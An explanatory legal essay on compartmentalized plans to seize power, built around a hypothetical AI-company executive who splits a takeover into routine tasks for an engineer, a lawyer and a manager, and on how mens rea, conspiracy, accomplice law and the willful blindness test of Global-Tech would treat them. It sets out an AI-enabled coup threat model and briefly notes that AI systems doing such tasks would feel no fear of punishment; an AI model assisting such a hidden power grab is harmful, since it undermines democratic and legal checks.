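# Compartmentalized plans, unwitting helpers and the willful blindness doctrine

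## Why does it matter what the helpers in a seizure of power know?

A seizure of power happens when a small group unlawfully takes control of a state or gains comparable power. Coups are the most familiar example. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might help people stage coups, distinguishes two main types in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to take important buildings and announce over the radio that they are now in charge. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state gradually removes the checks on the office, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, until the old legal order is gone, though it is hard to say exactly when that happens. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian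 by 2020.

Either type takes more than one person. The leader knows the whole plan and directs it. Helpers carry out tasks that advance the plan, whether or not they know of it. A leader can keep them from knowing through compartmentalization, which means dividing work and information so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Armies, intelligence services and companies do this routinely for legitimate reasons. Compartmentalizing a crime raises a legal problem, because many serious offences require the accused to have known certain facts, and if no helper knows enough, perhaps none of them is guilty.

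Suppose the leader is an executive at a company that builds advanced AI systems. The executive asks an engineer to change who can approve access to the company's most capable model, a lawyer to write a memo on emergency powers, and a manager to lease computing capacity. Each task is ordinary, and a large company might do all three in the same month. Together, the tasks give a few people control of a powerful model, computers to run it on, and a legal argument to use when they seize power.

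### What the leader and the helpers have to fear

A leader who tries and fails may stand trial for treason. A leader who succeeds will probably never stand trial at all, since the new government controls the prosecutors and can put pressure on the judges. Courts have sometimes gone further and given the new order their blessing. In the *Dosso* case of the late 1950s, as Kirkby recounts in *Inventing Necessity*, Pakistan's Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that a revolution creates a new legal order if and only if it proves effective and so becomes a "basic law-creating fact". Courts in Uganda and Southern Rhodesia reasoned in a similar way. According to *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* (1971), judges appointed under one constitution considered themselves bound to recognise laws made under another, whatever their own politics. (The *Grundnorm* is the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's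 name for the basic rule from which a legal system draws its validity.)

Courts may not recognize a new regime as legal immediately. *Legal Politics* (1968) describes a period of manoeuvre in Rhodesia between the courts and the rebels, who badly wanted legal recognition and had to wait for it. A leader can reasonably fear that delay, but one who is confident of winning has little reason to fear the courts in the long run.

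The threat of punishment is more likely to deter helpers than leaders, because helpers gain less from success. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader and a helper both put the chance of success at 90 percent and count punishment after a failure as a loss of 100, so each faces an expected loss of 10. If the leader values ruling the country at 1,000, the expected gain is 900 and the threat of prison hardly matters. If the helper would get a promotion worth 5, the expected gain is only 4.5 and it makes sense to refuse. The helper could also be punished after a success, because a victorious leader may find it convenient to let a few subordinates take the blame. If the chance of that after a success is one in ten, the helper's expected loss rises from 10 to 19.

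In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* that a president is absolutely immune from prosecution for conduct within the office's exclusive constitutional authority. Critics feared that a president could now order the assassination of a rival and never be prosecuted for it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in the early 2000s, replied in Lawfare that even if the ruling did protect the president in that case, the next president could still prosecute the soldiers who carried out the order. He recalled that when he was in government, the threat of criminal sanction for subordinates was "a very powerful check" on officials. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) cites two federal statutes, one against conspiring to deprive people of their constitutional rights and one against officials who willfully do so. Both allow the death penalty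 in the most extreme cases. An earlier version of the paper restates the general rule that agents remain personally liable for unlawful acts their principal told them to commit.

Goldsmith's check has weaknesses. Molly Nixon of the Cato Institute (2026) warns that a president can use pardons to manage officials, protecting those who obey from criminal punishment. According to the Cato Institute's summary, Nixon grants that pardons can also protect officials from vindictive prosecution. However, a president may break a promise to pardon, and a pardon covers only federal offences. Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, says commentators have largely overlooked what the immunity ruling implies for officials who carry out a president's orders, so those officials may be less exposed to prosecution than Goldsmith assumed.

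### Why a leader needs other people, and what ignorance does to them

O'Keefe et al. observe that an elected head of state who wanted to become a dictator would need the military, the police, other security forces and the bureaucracy. Individuals in all of them can refuse to cooperate. Workers in the wider economy can also resist, which makes a coup less profitable. On AXRP, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Leaders of executive coups also can rarely be open about what they want, and have to come up with justifications that their supporters will accept.

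A leader can seize power with the active help of a modest minority, as long as a great many other people do nothing. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. If a tenth of the army seizes the right buildings, keeps the main commanders quiet and broadcasts a believable claim of victory, the rest may go along, even though most of them preferred the old government, because none of them can tell what the others think.

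Singh's account also shows when the law can deter helpers. If the chance of success rises to 99 percent for the helper whose promotion is worth 5, and we ignore the risk of abandonment, the expected loss falls to 1 and the expected gain is 4.95, so joining is now in the helper's interest. The threat of prosecution may therefore have very little effect once the plotters have taken the radio station. It has the most effect during the preparations, while the outcome is uncertain and the leader is still asking engineers, lawyers and managers for help.

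Those are also the tasks that a leader can most easily present as routine. A person who understands what a task is for may refuse out of fear of punishment, or because they want no part in it. Ignorance removes both reasons. The engineer who believes the access change is routine maintenance has no prison term to weigh against the trouble of refusing, and no reason to feel guilty. Raising the penalty does not restore the fear, because a longer sentence does not frighten someone who sees no crime. (AI systems that did such work in place of people would lack the fear altogether, as O'Keefe et al. point out.) Ignorance also creates a risk for the leader, because an unwitting helper, one who does not know that the task serves a crime, has no reason to keep quiet about it and may well mention the new approval list to colleagues.

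### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, and American law has no single set of terms for it. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Mens Rea*, counts dozens of terms in federal statutes, many of them undefined. The closest thing to a shared set is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal legislation that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. The Code has no legal force itself, but many states borrowed from it and federal judges use its definitions. It recognises four mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy. Each can be illustrated with an example from driving.

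A person acts with purpose when they consciously aim to cause a result or to engage in a certain kind of conduct. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) gives the example of a driver who steers straight at a hated neighbour, wanting to hit him.

To act knowingly, a person must be aware that a circumstance exists or that a result is practically certain to follow, but need not want either. The same opinion gives the example of a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and drives on, knowing he will hit the pedestrian even though he would prefer a clear road. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) quotes Justice Kagan's explanation that a person knows a result is coming "whatever his affirmative desire". An engineer who understood exactly what the access change would lead to would still have acted knowingly,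 even if they hoped the plot would collapse.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Kavanaugh (2021), dissenting in *Borden v. United States*, gives the example of someone who drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood and hits a child. The driver saw the danger but neither wanted the collision nor thought it practically certain.

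A person is negligent if they don't see a danger they should have seen. An example is a driver who reverses out of a driveway without looking behind them, never thinking that a child might be there. The Code again requires a gross departure, here from the care a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not enough.

For a divided plan, the important boundary is between knowledge and recklessness. It can make a large legal difference, even though Kavanaugh calls the line thin and the difference one of degree, which seems right as psychology. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried a maximum of ten years. Three earlier convictions for violent felonies would have raised his sentence to at least fifteen. One of his three earlier convictions was for reckless assault, and the justices held by five votes to four that it did not count as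 a violent felony.

Whether a helper is convicted can depend on the same distinction. If a statute requires knowledge, an engineer who saw a risk and went ahead anyway is not guilty, unless a court can treat that state of mind as knowledge. If the statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough under the Code, and the same engineer may be convicted. How well compartmentalization protects helpers therefore depends on the offence charged.

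### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about law

The engineer may not know that the executive means to use the new access rules to take power. This is ignorance of fact, and under the Code it is a defence whenever it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. If the engineer knows about the takeover but believes that emergency powers make it lawful, that is ignorance of law. It is usually not a defence, because an offence does not normally require the accused to know that the conduct is criminal.

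There are narrow exceptions. A defendant may rely on a reasonable reading of an official statement of the law, such as a statute, a court decision or an interpretation by the public officer responsible for that law, even if the statement later turns out to be wrong. The defendant must show that this is more likely than not what happened. A memo from the company's own lawyer does not qualify. An opinion from a government's legal officers might, which gives a leader who already runs the government an advantage over a company executive.

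A cover purpose, the false reason a leader gives for a task, works by producing a mistake of fact. The false reason can itself be criminal. A leader might tell the manager that the leased computers will help the company evade tax, expecting that someone who would refuse to help with a coup might still agree to that. Under the Code, the manager has no complete defence if the facts as the manager believed them would also have been a crime, but the mistake reduces the offence to the grade of the one the manager thought they were committing. The manager is therefore guilty of a much less serious offence than the leader.

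### The informed, the deceived and the suspicious

An informed helper knows what the task is for. If the engineer knows the whole plan and makes the change anyway, compartmentalization helps neither the engineer nor the planner, and the engineer faces the full threat of punishment that the law provides.

A deceived helper believes the cover story. In an example from O'Keefe et al., a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold a medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden but not the medical staff, because an honest mistake over treatment does not ordinarily violate a prisoner's constitutional rights. That rule covers civil damages, but criminal law works in much the same way when the offence requires knowledge, holding the warden responsible and not the pharmacist.

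A helper who suspects wrongdoing is harder to classify. Suppose the engineer notices that the new list of approvers includes only two people, both close to the executive, and that the request skipped the usual review. The engineer hasn't been told the plan and doesn't quite believe the cover purpose. The engineer thinks something may be badly wrong but makes the change without asking. This looks like recklessness under the Code's definitions, but courts may still treat it as knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011, the engineer must have believed there was a high probability of the crime and taken deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. An engineer who had a vague worry and got on with the job may meet neither requirement.

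## How much of the plan must a helper know to be guilty?

Suppose the plot at the AI company fails, and a federal prosecutor must decide how to charge the engineer, the lawyer and the manager. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which contains most federal crimes, has no offence called a coup. The nearest offences differ in what the accused must have known.

| Offence | Key words | Longest prison term |
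|---|---|---|
| Seditious conspiracy (section 2384) | two or more people "conspire to overthrow, put down, or to destroy by force" the government | 20 years |
| Rebellion or insurrection (section 2383) | "incites, sets on foot, assists, or engages in" a rebellion | 10 years |
| Material support (section 2339A) | provides support "knowing or intending" that it will serve a listed crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
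| Unauthorized computer access (section 1030) | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" | 1 to 10 years for most first offences |

Seditious conspiracy covers only plans to use force, since every branch of the section mentions either force or levying war. A president who takes over by filling the courts with loyalists does not commit it. But the plotters need not aim their force at the whole government, because an agreement to use force to "prevent, hinder, or delay the execution of any law" is also enough. A security guard who agrees to help, believing that the executive only wants armed men to keep federal inspectors out of a data centre for a day, has probably joined a seditious conspiracy even if the guard knows nothing about the takeover.

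The offence also requires an agreement between at least two people. If only the executive knows that the plan involves force, nobody else has agreed to it, so the executive isn't guilty of this offence either. The executive can still be charged with crimes carried out through innocent people.

The crime of rebellion requires no agreement, and the word "assists" plainly covers helpers. The statute specifies no mental state, but federal courts usually presume that Congress meant to require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal, whereas the Model Penal Code would accept recklessness. An engineer who had no idea that a rebellion was coming would probably not be guilty of assisting one. If the plot amounts to treason, a helper who owes allegiance to the United States and learns of the treason, even after finishing the task, commits a separate offence, misprision of treason, by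 concealing it and not promptly reporting it. That offence carries up to seven years in prison.

*Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), a Congressional Research Service overview, counts the material support laws among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism statutes. The U.S. Code defines such support to include almost any property or service, such as expert advice, communications equipment and facilities, so leased computers or a legal memo could qualify. But the prosecutor must prove that the helper knew or intended that the support would go towards one of the listed crimes. The crimes that section 2339A itself names include killing or kidnapping the president or members of Congress, but not rebellion or seditious conspiracy. A neighbouring section requires less knowledge. Under it, a person who shelters a terrorist can be guilty if they had "reasonable grounds to believe"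 that the other person had committed certain crimes or was about to.

Knowledge of the wider plan hardly matters for unauthorized computer access. Under the U.S. Code, the question is whether the accused intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or used permitted access to obtain or alter information they were not entitled to. Someone who breaks into a government network as a prank can be guilty without suspecting a plot. If the intruder also causes damage, recklessness about the damage is enough for one version of the offence, and a less serious version specifies no mental state for the damage. However, an engineer whose job includes maintaining the approval list, and who changes it on the executive's instructions, has probably not accessed anything without authorization.

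### What a conspirator must know

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The general federal conspiracy statute also requires that one of the conspirators take a step to carry it out, though that step need not itself be a crime.

In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), a case about whiskey and wartime price controls, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of a scheme each member must know to be guilty. In the winter of 1943–44, two railway carloads of about 2,000 cases each reached San Francisco. A local wholesaler passed the whiskey through its books for $2 a case, on behalf of an owner whom investigators never identified. Several men from other trades, including the owners of a drugstore and a pawn shop, found tavern keepers to buy it. Each buyer wrote the wholesaler a cheque for $24.50 a case, just under the legal ceiling of $25.27, and gave the salesman another $30 to $40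 a case in cash.

The Court upheld the salesmen's convictions even though the evidence did not show that they knew about the hidden owner. A prosecutor must show the "essential nature of the plan" and the defendant's connection with it, but need not show that the defendant knew every detail or who else took part. Justice Rutledge wrote that otherwise conspirators "would go free by their very ingenuity".

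*Blumenthal* does not allow a court to convict a helper who lacks the fact that makes the plan a crime. The salesmen took the illegal cash themselves, and knowing the owner's name would not have helped them judge whether the sales were lawful. The engineer who believes the access change is routine does lack the fact that makes the plan a crime, so the case is less of a problem for a leader who relies on compartmentalization than it may seem.

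The case is more useful against people who claim not to have known. The wholesaler's owner and sales manager admitted handling the whiskey for someone else, but nobody proved directly that they knew about the cash. The Court thought the jury could infer that they knew, because whiskey was scarce, the black market was busy, and the hidden owner stood to make at most 77 cents a case if the sales were legal. Similarly, if the manager leased the computers through a string of shell companies at twice the market price, a jury might not believe that the manager thought it was ordinary business.

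The U.S. Supreme Court limited what counts as a single conspiracy in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown, a broker, took a 5 percent commission to obtain government-backed home improvement loans for people he knew wanted the money for other things. One borrower used his loan to open a law office. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, although the evidence showed at least eight separate groups with nothing in common except Brown. The government described the pattern as spokes meeting at a common centre, and the Court added that no rim enclosed them. The borrowers may well have been guilty of conspiring with Brown, but the Court reversed the convictions because the trial had mixed each borrower's case with other people's crimes. Justice Rutledge wrote that guilt "remains individual and personal, even as respects conspiracies."

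A divided plan is arranged like Brown's, with the executive at the centre and the engineer, the lawyer and the manager on separate spokes. It also resembles the whiskey scheme, because every task serves the same goal. Which case applies depends on what the helpers know about that goal.

If the engineer and the manager both know that the executive means to seize power by force, and both agree to help, *Blumenthal* applies. They may never have heard of each other, but each must realise that a plan of that size involves other people. If both believe innocent cover stories, neither has agreed to commit a crime, so neither is in a conspiracy with the executive. Suppose instead that the manager thinks the task helps the company evade tax, while the engineer thinks it hides safety failures from a regulator. The executive has made two separate corrupt agreements. Under *Kotteakos*, a prosecutor could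 not merge them into one conspiracy to overthrow the government, even though the executive privately meant both to serve that purpose.

People who do join a conspiracy can become liable for more than they discussed. In *Pinkerton v. United States*, also from 1946, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a conspirator may be responsible for reasonably foreseeable crimes that other members commit in furtherance of the conspiracy. A helper who knowingly joined a plan to storm a federal building could be guilty of a shooting that nobody had mentioned. *Pinkerton* would not make the manager who agreed to tax evasion responsible for a coup, because a coup does not further a tax fraud. The Court had already said in *Braverman v. United States* (1942) that the agreement determines the nature and extent of a conspiracy.

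### What an accomplice must know, and when

A prosecutor who cannot prove an agreement may still be able to convict a helper as an accomplice. Federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a crime as though they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) set out what an accomplice must do and know.

Justus Rosemond went with two others to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs. Someone from the sellers' car then fired several shots, but witnesses disagreed about who it was. Prosecutors charged Rosemond under a law against using a gun during a drug crime, arguing that even if he had not fired, he had aided the man who did.

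Rosemond's part in the drug deal was all the conduct that accomplice liability required, even if someone else handled the gun, because helping with one part of a crime helps with the whole. Kagan wrote that a strategy of "you take that element, I'll take this one" would free neither person. A manager who only leases computers has therefore done enough to be an accomplice to a crime in which the computers are used. Whether the manager is guilty then depends on what they knew and intended.

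The intent requirement is much stricter. The accomplice's intent must extend to "the specific and entire crime charged", and an intent to help with a different or lesser offence is usually not enough. Rosemond asked the Court to also require that an accomplice desire the use of a gun, but the Court refused. In law, a person who takes an active part in a crime, knowing what it involves, intends that crime, whether they take part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". An engineer who knowingly helped with the takeover could not escape guilt by proving that they had argued against it.

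The accomplice must also know early enough to do something about it. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Supreme Court sent Rosemond's case back. Kagan gives the example of a man who agrees to a drug sale on condition that nobody brings a gun. In the middle of the exchange, he notices one under his partner's jacket. Backing out then might be more dangerous than finishing, and a jury may find that he never meant to help with an armed sale.

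A soldier who learns in the back of a truck that the training exercise is really a coup is in a similar position. Most of the company's helpers would have more time than the soldier. If the manager learns in March what the computers are for and renews the lease in April, the manager is knowingly helping. If an engineer changes the approval list in January and learns the truth in February, the January work does not make the engineer an accomplice, but helping to keep the change in place afterward may.

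A footnote in the *Rosemond* opinion leaves open how to treat people who only incidentally make a crime easier, such as a gun dealer who knows what a customer plans but does not care. A company that rents computers to a customer it knows to be plotting a coup might argue that it belongs in this group.

### How closely the helper's idea must match the crime

English law also protects the ignorant helper. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), the UK Supreme Court's main judgment on accomplices, requires an accomplice to intend to assist or encourage the crime and to know any existing facts that make it criminal. It cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which a builder sold a house for £250 more than the regulations allowed, taking the extra money in advance. Two partners in the law firm that handled the sale did not know about the extra payment. Magistrates convicted them of aiding the offence,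 but a higher court quashed the convictions. The company lawyer who writes a memo on emergency powers without knowing what it is for would have the same defence.

Under English law, a helper can be guilty if he knows what type of crime is planned, even if he doesn't know the details. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought oxygen-cutting equipment for other people, who used it about six weeks later to break into a London bank. He admitted suspecting that they wanted it for something illegal, perhaps breaking up stolen goods, but denied knowing about the bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction. It said the prosecution had to prove he knew they intended a crime of that type, not merely something illegal, but did not have to prove he knew which bank or when.

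*DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978) dealt with a helper who expected one of several crimes. Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group. He guided a car full of men to a country inn, knowing that they were going to attack it but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. They used a bomb. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because a bombing was one of the crimes he had expected and deliberately helped with.

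*Jogee* kept this rule but changed how the law treats foresight. For about thirty years, English courts had convicted people of a companion's second crime if they set out together on one crime and foresaw that the companion might commit the other. The UK Supreme Court (2016) decided that this had been a mistake, and that foresight is only evidence, though sometimes strong evidence, of an intention to help. Hughes and Toulson therefore restate the *Maxwell* rule to require that the crime fall within the range that the helper *intentionally* assisted. The rule in *Bainbridge* also survives, since the Lords had approved it in *Maxwell*.

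After *Jogee*, foreseeing a coup as one possible result of the work is not enough to make a helper guilty, but a helper who is willing to assist with whatever the leader chooses may be. JUSTICE's *R v Jogee (Appellant)*, a summary by a law reform charity, gives the example of someone who sells weapons without caring how the buyer uses them. The indifferent dealer in Kagan's footnote therefore seems easier to convict under English law than under federal law.

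### A helper who suspects the wrong crime

The manager in the earlier example leases computers believing they will help the company evade tax. Neither a federal court nor an English court would convict the manager of helping to overthrow the government. Under federal law, an agreement to evade tax is not an agreement to use force against the state, and an intention to help with tax evasion does not cover an insurrection. Under English law, tax evasion and insurrection are not the same type of crime. The principle is old. Hughes and Toulson quote Michael Foster, an eighteenth-century judge, who wrote that if one person urges a felony and another deliberately commits a different kind, the one who commits it "will stand single in that offence".

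It is less clear whether the manager is guilty of a tax crime. If the executive made up the tax scheme and nobody evaded any tax, there may be no tax offence for the manager to have assisted. A federal conspiracy charge would also be difficult, because the courts generally require at least two people who really agree, and the executive was pretending. A federal prosecutor cannot use the Model Penal Code's reduced grade for such mistakes, because Congress has not adopted it. An English prosecutor could use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime that one believes will happen, whether or not anyone commits it.

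The two systems are more likely to produce different results for a manager who suspects more than one possible crime. Suppose the manager thinks the computers are for either tax fraud or breaking into government networks, does not mind which, and signs the lease. The executive then uses them to break into government networks as part of the takeover. In England, the manager could be guilty of the break-in because it is one of the crimes the manager was willing to assist. In a federal court, the manager could argue that *Rosemond* requires advance knowledge of the crime charged, and that thinking of it as one of two possibilities is not knowledge. That argument might fail, but it is more likely to succeed there than in England. In either country, a conviction for the computer crime would not make the manager guilty of the seizure of power.

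In England, a cover story about a less serious crime can protect a helper much less if that crime risks injury. Someone who takes part in an unlawful act is guilty of manslaughter if any reasonable person would have seen that the act risked some harm and a person dies as a result. A helper who expected the others only to rough up a guard could therefore be convicted over the guard's death. Hughes and Toulson make an exception for an overwhelming act that nobody in the helper's position could have contemplated. The manager who expected tax evasion faces no comparable risk, because leasing computers for a tax fraud does not physically endanger anyone.

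A manager who suspects tax evasion and deliberately avoids finding out more has not obviously been willfully blind to a coup. A federal appeals court confronted this kind of difficulty in *United States v. Macias* (2015), where a man said he thought the cash he was helping to move came from smuggling people, not drugs.

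## What did Global-Tech v. SEB decide about willful blindness?

Under the willful blindness doctrine, a court may treat the engineer who suspected the plot as knowing about it. The doctrine developed in criminal cases, but its current test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers.

### The doctrine before 2011

English judges began using the doctrine in the 1860s and had firmly established it by the end of the century. The classic example is an innkeeper who believes that guests are gambling in the back room and deliberately stays out.

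One of the earliest American examples of willful blindness is the jury charge in *United States v. Houghton*, an 1882 case in the District Court of New Jersey. The customs collector at Perth Amboy had certified a false payroll for boat crews. He said that his deputy ran the boat service and that he knew nothing about the fraud, but the deputy testified that the collector had known everything. Judge Nixon told the jurors that a man may not "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. They convicted the collector and recommended mercy. Nixon also said that once people have facts that suggest a question, the law presumes they know whatever they could learn by asking it. That rule would cover people who were merely careless, and later courts narrowed it.

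The Supreme Court decided *Spurr v. United States* in 1899. Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, had certified four cheques worth about $95,600 for a firm of cotton traders whose account was overdrawn. The statute punished only willful violations, and Spurr testified that he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time and that they had told him the money was there. Other evidence suggested that the cashier had also misled the bank's directors. The Court wrote that jurors may presume "evil design" if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of the state of an account. But if Spurr's story was true, he was a deceived helper who had asked the right people and believed their answers. The Court said he was entitled to the full benefit of that defence, and it ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly explained to the jurors that the violation had to be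 willful.

The Model Penal Code made the idea part of its definition of knowledge. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows that a fact exists if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The drafters called it a "subtle but important question" whether such people act knowingly or recklessly, and chose knowledge for existing facts but not for the future results of a person's own conduct. The executive's plan is an existing fact, even if nobody has acted on it yet, so the high-probability test applies to the engineer's knowledge of it. The fall of the government would be a future result of the new access rules, so the Code requires the engineer to be practically certain that it will happen.

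The best-known American willful blindness case before 2011 is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend drove from Los Angeles to Mexico, where a stranger in a Tijuana bar who called himself Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused, later explaining that "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted. A drug agent testified that Jewell admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. Jewell had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate it. A secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana.

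The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Lawyers call this kind of direction an ostrich instruction. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction nine to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are less than certain about.

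Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, wrote the dissent. He preferred the Code's definition and objected that the instruction omitted both of its conditions. The first was awareness of a high probability. In Kennedy's example, a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The trial judge had also failed to tell the jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed that the car contained no drugs. The majority agreed that the trial judge should have been more direct on both points, but thought the instruction implied them.

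### How Pentalpha copied the fryer

SEB, a French company, invented a home deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool, and got a U.S. patent for it in 1991. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

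Pentalpha then hired an attorney to study whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The attorney did not find SEB's patent. In August 1997 he wrote a letter advising that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found, and Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam the same month. Sunbeam undercut SEB's prices, and SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Pentalpha learned of the lawsuit in April and then sold the fryer to two more American companies.

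After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha, claiming among other things that it had actively induced its customers to infringe the patent. The jury found for SEB. Pentalpha objected that it had not known about the patent before April 1998, and there was no direct evidence that it had. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, still upheld the verdict, reasoning that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB held a patent.

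### The two requirements

The Supreme Court held that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. It also held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness counts as this knowledge. Under Justice Alito's test, a willfully blind person must "subjectively believe" that the fact is highly probable (the belief requirement) and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact" (the avoidance requirement). "Subjectively" means that the test depends on the defendant's own belief, not on what a sensible person would have believed. Alito did not say what percentage makes a probability high.

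Alito wanted the two requirements to separate willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. An engineer who overlooks the odd approval list, or who sees a risk and carries on anyway, is not willfully blind. The engineer would have to believe a plot was highly probable and then do something to avoid finding out, such as stopping a colleague who was about to explain the list. Drawing on the English scholar Glanville Williams, Alito wrote that such a person "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

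The Federal Circuit's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, met neither requirement. A known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth.

The Court still affirmed the judgment because it thought the evidence against Pentalpha was strong enough to meet the stricter test. The company's president, John Sham, had researched the market, in which SEB's sales were growing. Pentalpha had copied nearly the whole fryer, which suggested that it considered the technology advanced and valuable. Sham was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack U.S. patent markings. The Court found it even more telling that Sham had not told the attorney about SEB's design. Alito could see no motive for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at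 trial whether the attorney would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that patent searches are not easy.

No jury applied the new test to Pentalpha. The trial judge had used a different instruction, and Pentalpha had not challenged it in the Federal Circuit, so the justices refused to send the case back. They asked only whether a jury could have found willful blindness on this evidence. The case therefore gives little idea of how often jurors would find willful blindness under the new test.

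### The attorney who was not told

Pentalpha's attorney was an unwitting helper. His letter would have made the sales look lawful if anyone challenged them, but he wrote it without being told that the product was a copy, which might have led him to the patent. Nobody accused him of anything, and neither requirement for willful blindness seems to fit him. As far as the opinion shows, he had no reason to think he was examining a copy, and he did nothing to avoid finding out. The Court found evidence of willful blindness in Pentalpha, whose president had not told him about the copying.

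The lawyer at the AI company, who writes a memo on emergency powers without hearing what it is for, is in much the same position as the attorney in Global-Tech. The executive's silence is evidence against the executive, not a deliberate action by the lawyer. But Sham apparently kept the attorney ignorant so that he could stay unsure himself, since a better-informed attorney might have found the patent and told him about it. The executive already knows the whole plan, so a prosecutor doesn't need willful blindness to prove the executive's knowledge. A manager who thought a takeover highly probable, and who asked the lawyer to approve the computer lease but left out every detail that looked suspicious, would resemble Sham more closely.

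### How the test differs from the Model Penal Code

| Test | How likely the person must think the fact is | Must the person avoid learning it? | Exception for someone who disbelieves it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury instruction in *Jewell* | Not stated | Yes, with a "conscious purpose" | Not stated |
| Model Penal Code | Highly probable | No | Yes |
| Federal Circuit in *Global-Tech* | A known risk | No, indifference is enough | Not stated |
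| Supreme Court in *Global-Tech* | Highly probable | Yes, by "deliberate actions" | Not stated |

The Code has no avoidance requirement, so an engineer who thinks a plot highly probable, does not believe the innocent explanation and keeps working has knowledge under the Code. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would also have to show that the engineer did something to stay ignorant. The Code is more favourable to an engineer who recognises how suspicious the work looks but sincerely believes the cover purpose, because it expressly treats such a person as lacking knowledge.

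Alito wrote that the federal appeals courts "all appear to agree" on both requirements. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, objects that he passed over significant differences between them. According to Simons, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007), which Alito cited, does not require proof of deliberate avoidance. Alito also quoted an Eighth Circuit ruling that treats ignorance as deliberate if the defendant had notice that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". It is unclear whether failing to investigate counts as an action, which matters a good deal for a divided plan because doing nothing is the easiest option for a worried employee.

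### Kennedy's dissent

Thirty-five years after *Jewell*, Kennedy was the only justice to dissent. He agreed that inducing infringement requires knowledge, but wrote that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. He argued that someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not, and he did not see how that person could be said to know that it does.

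Kennedy also rejected the majority's two justifications. The first was the traditional view that willfully blind people are as culpable as those who know. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He thought the answer was not obvious and should be left to the political branches.

The second justification was precedent. Kennedy read *Spurr* to mean only that jurors may infer a wrongful intent from the circumstances, and he noted that the Court had never before let blindness replace a statutory requirement of knowledge. *Spurr* is an awkward precedent for the new test because its sentence about an officer who "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" also covers one who is "grossly indifferent" to the duty to check, and in 2011 the Court held that indifference was not enough.

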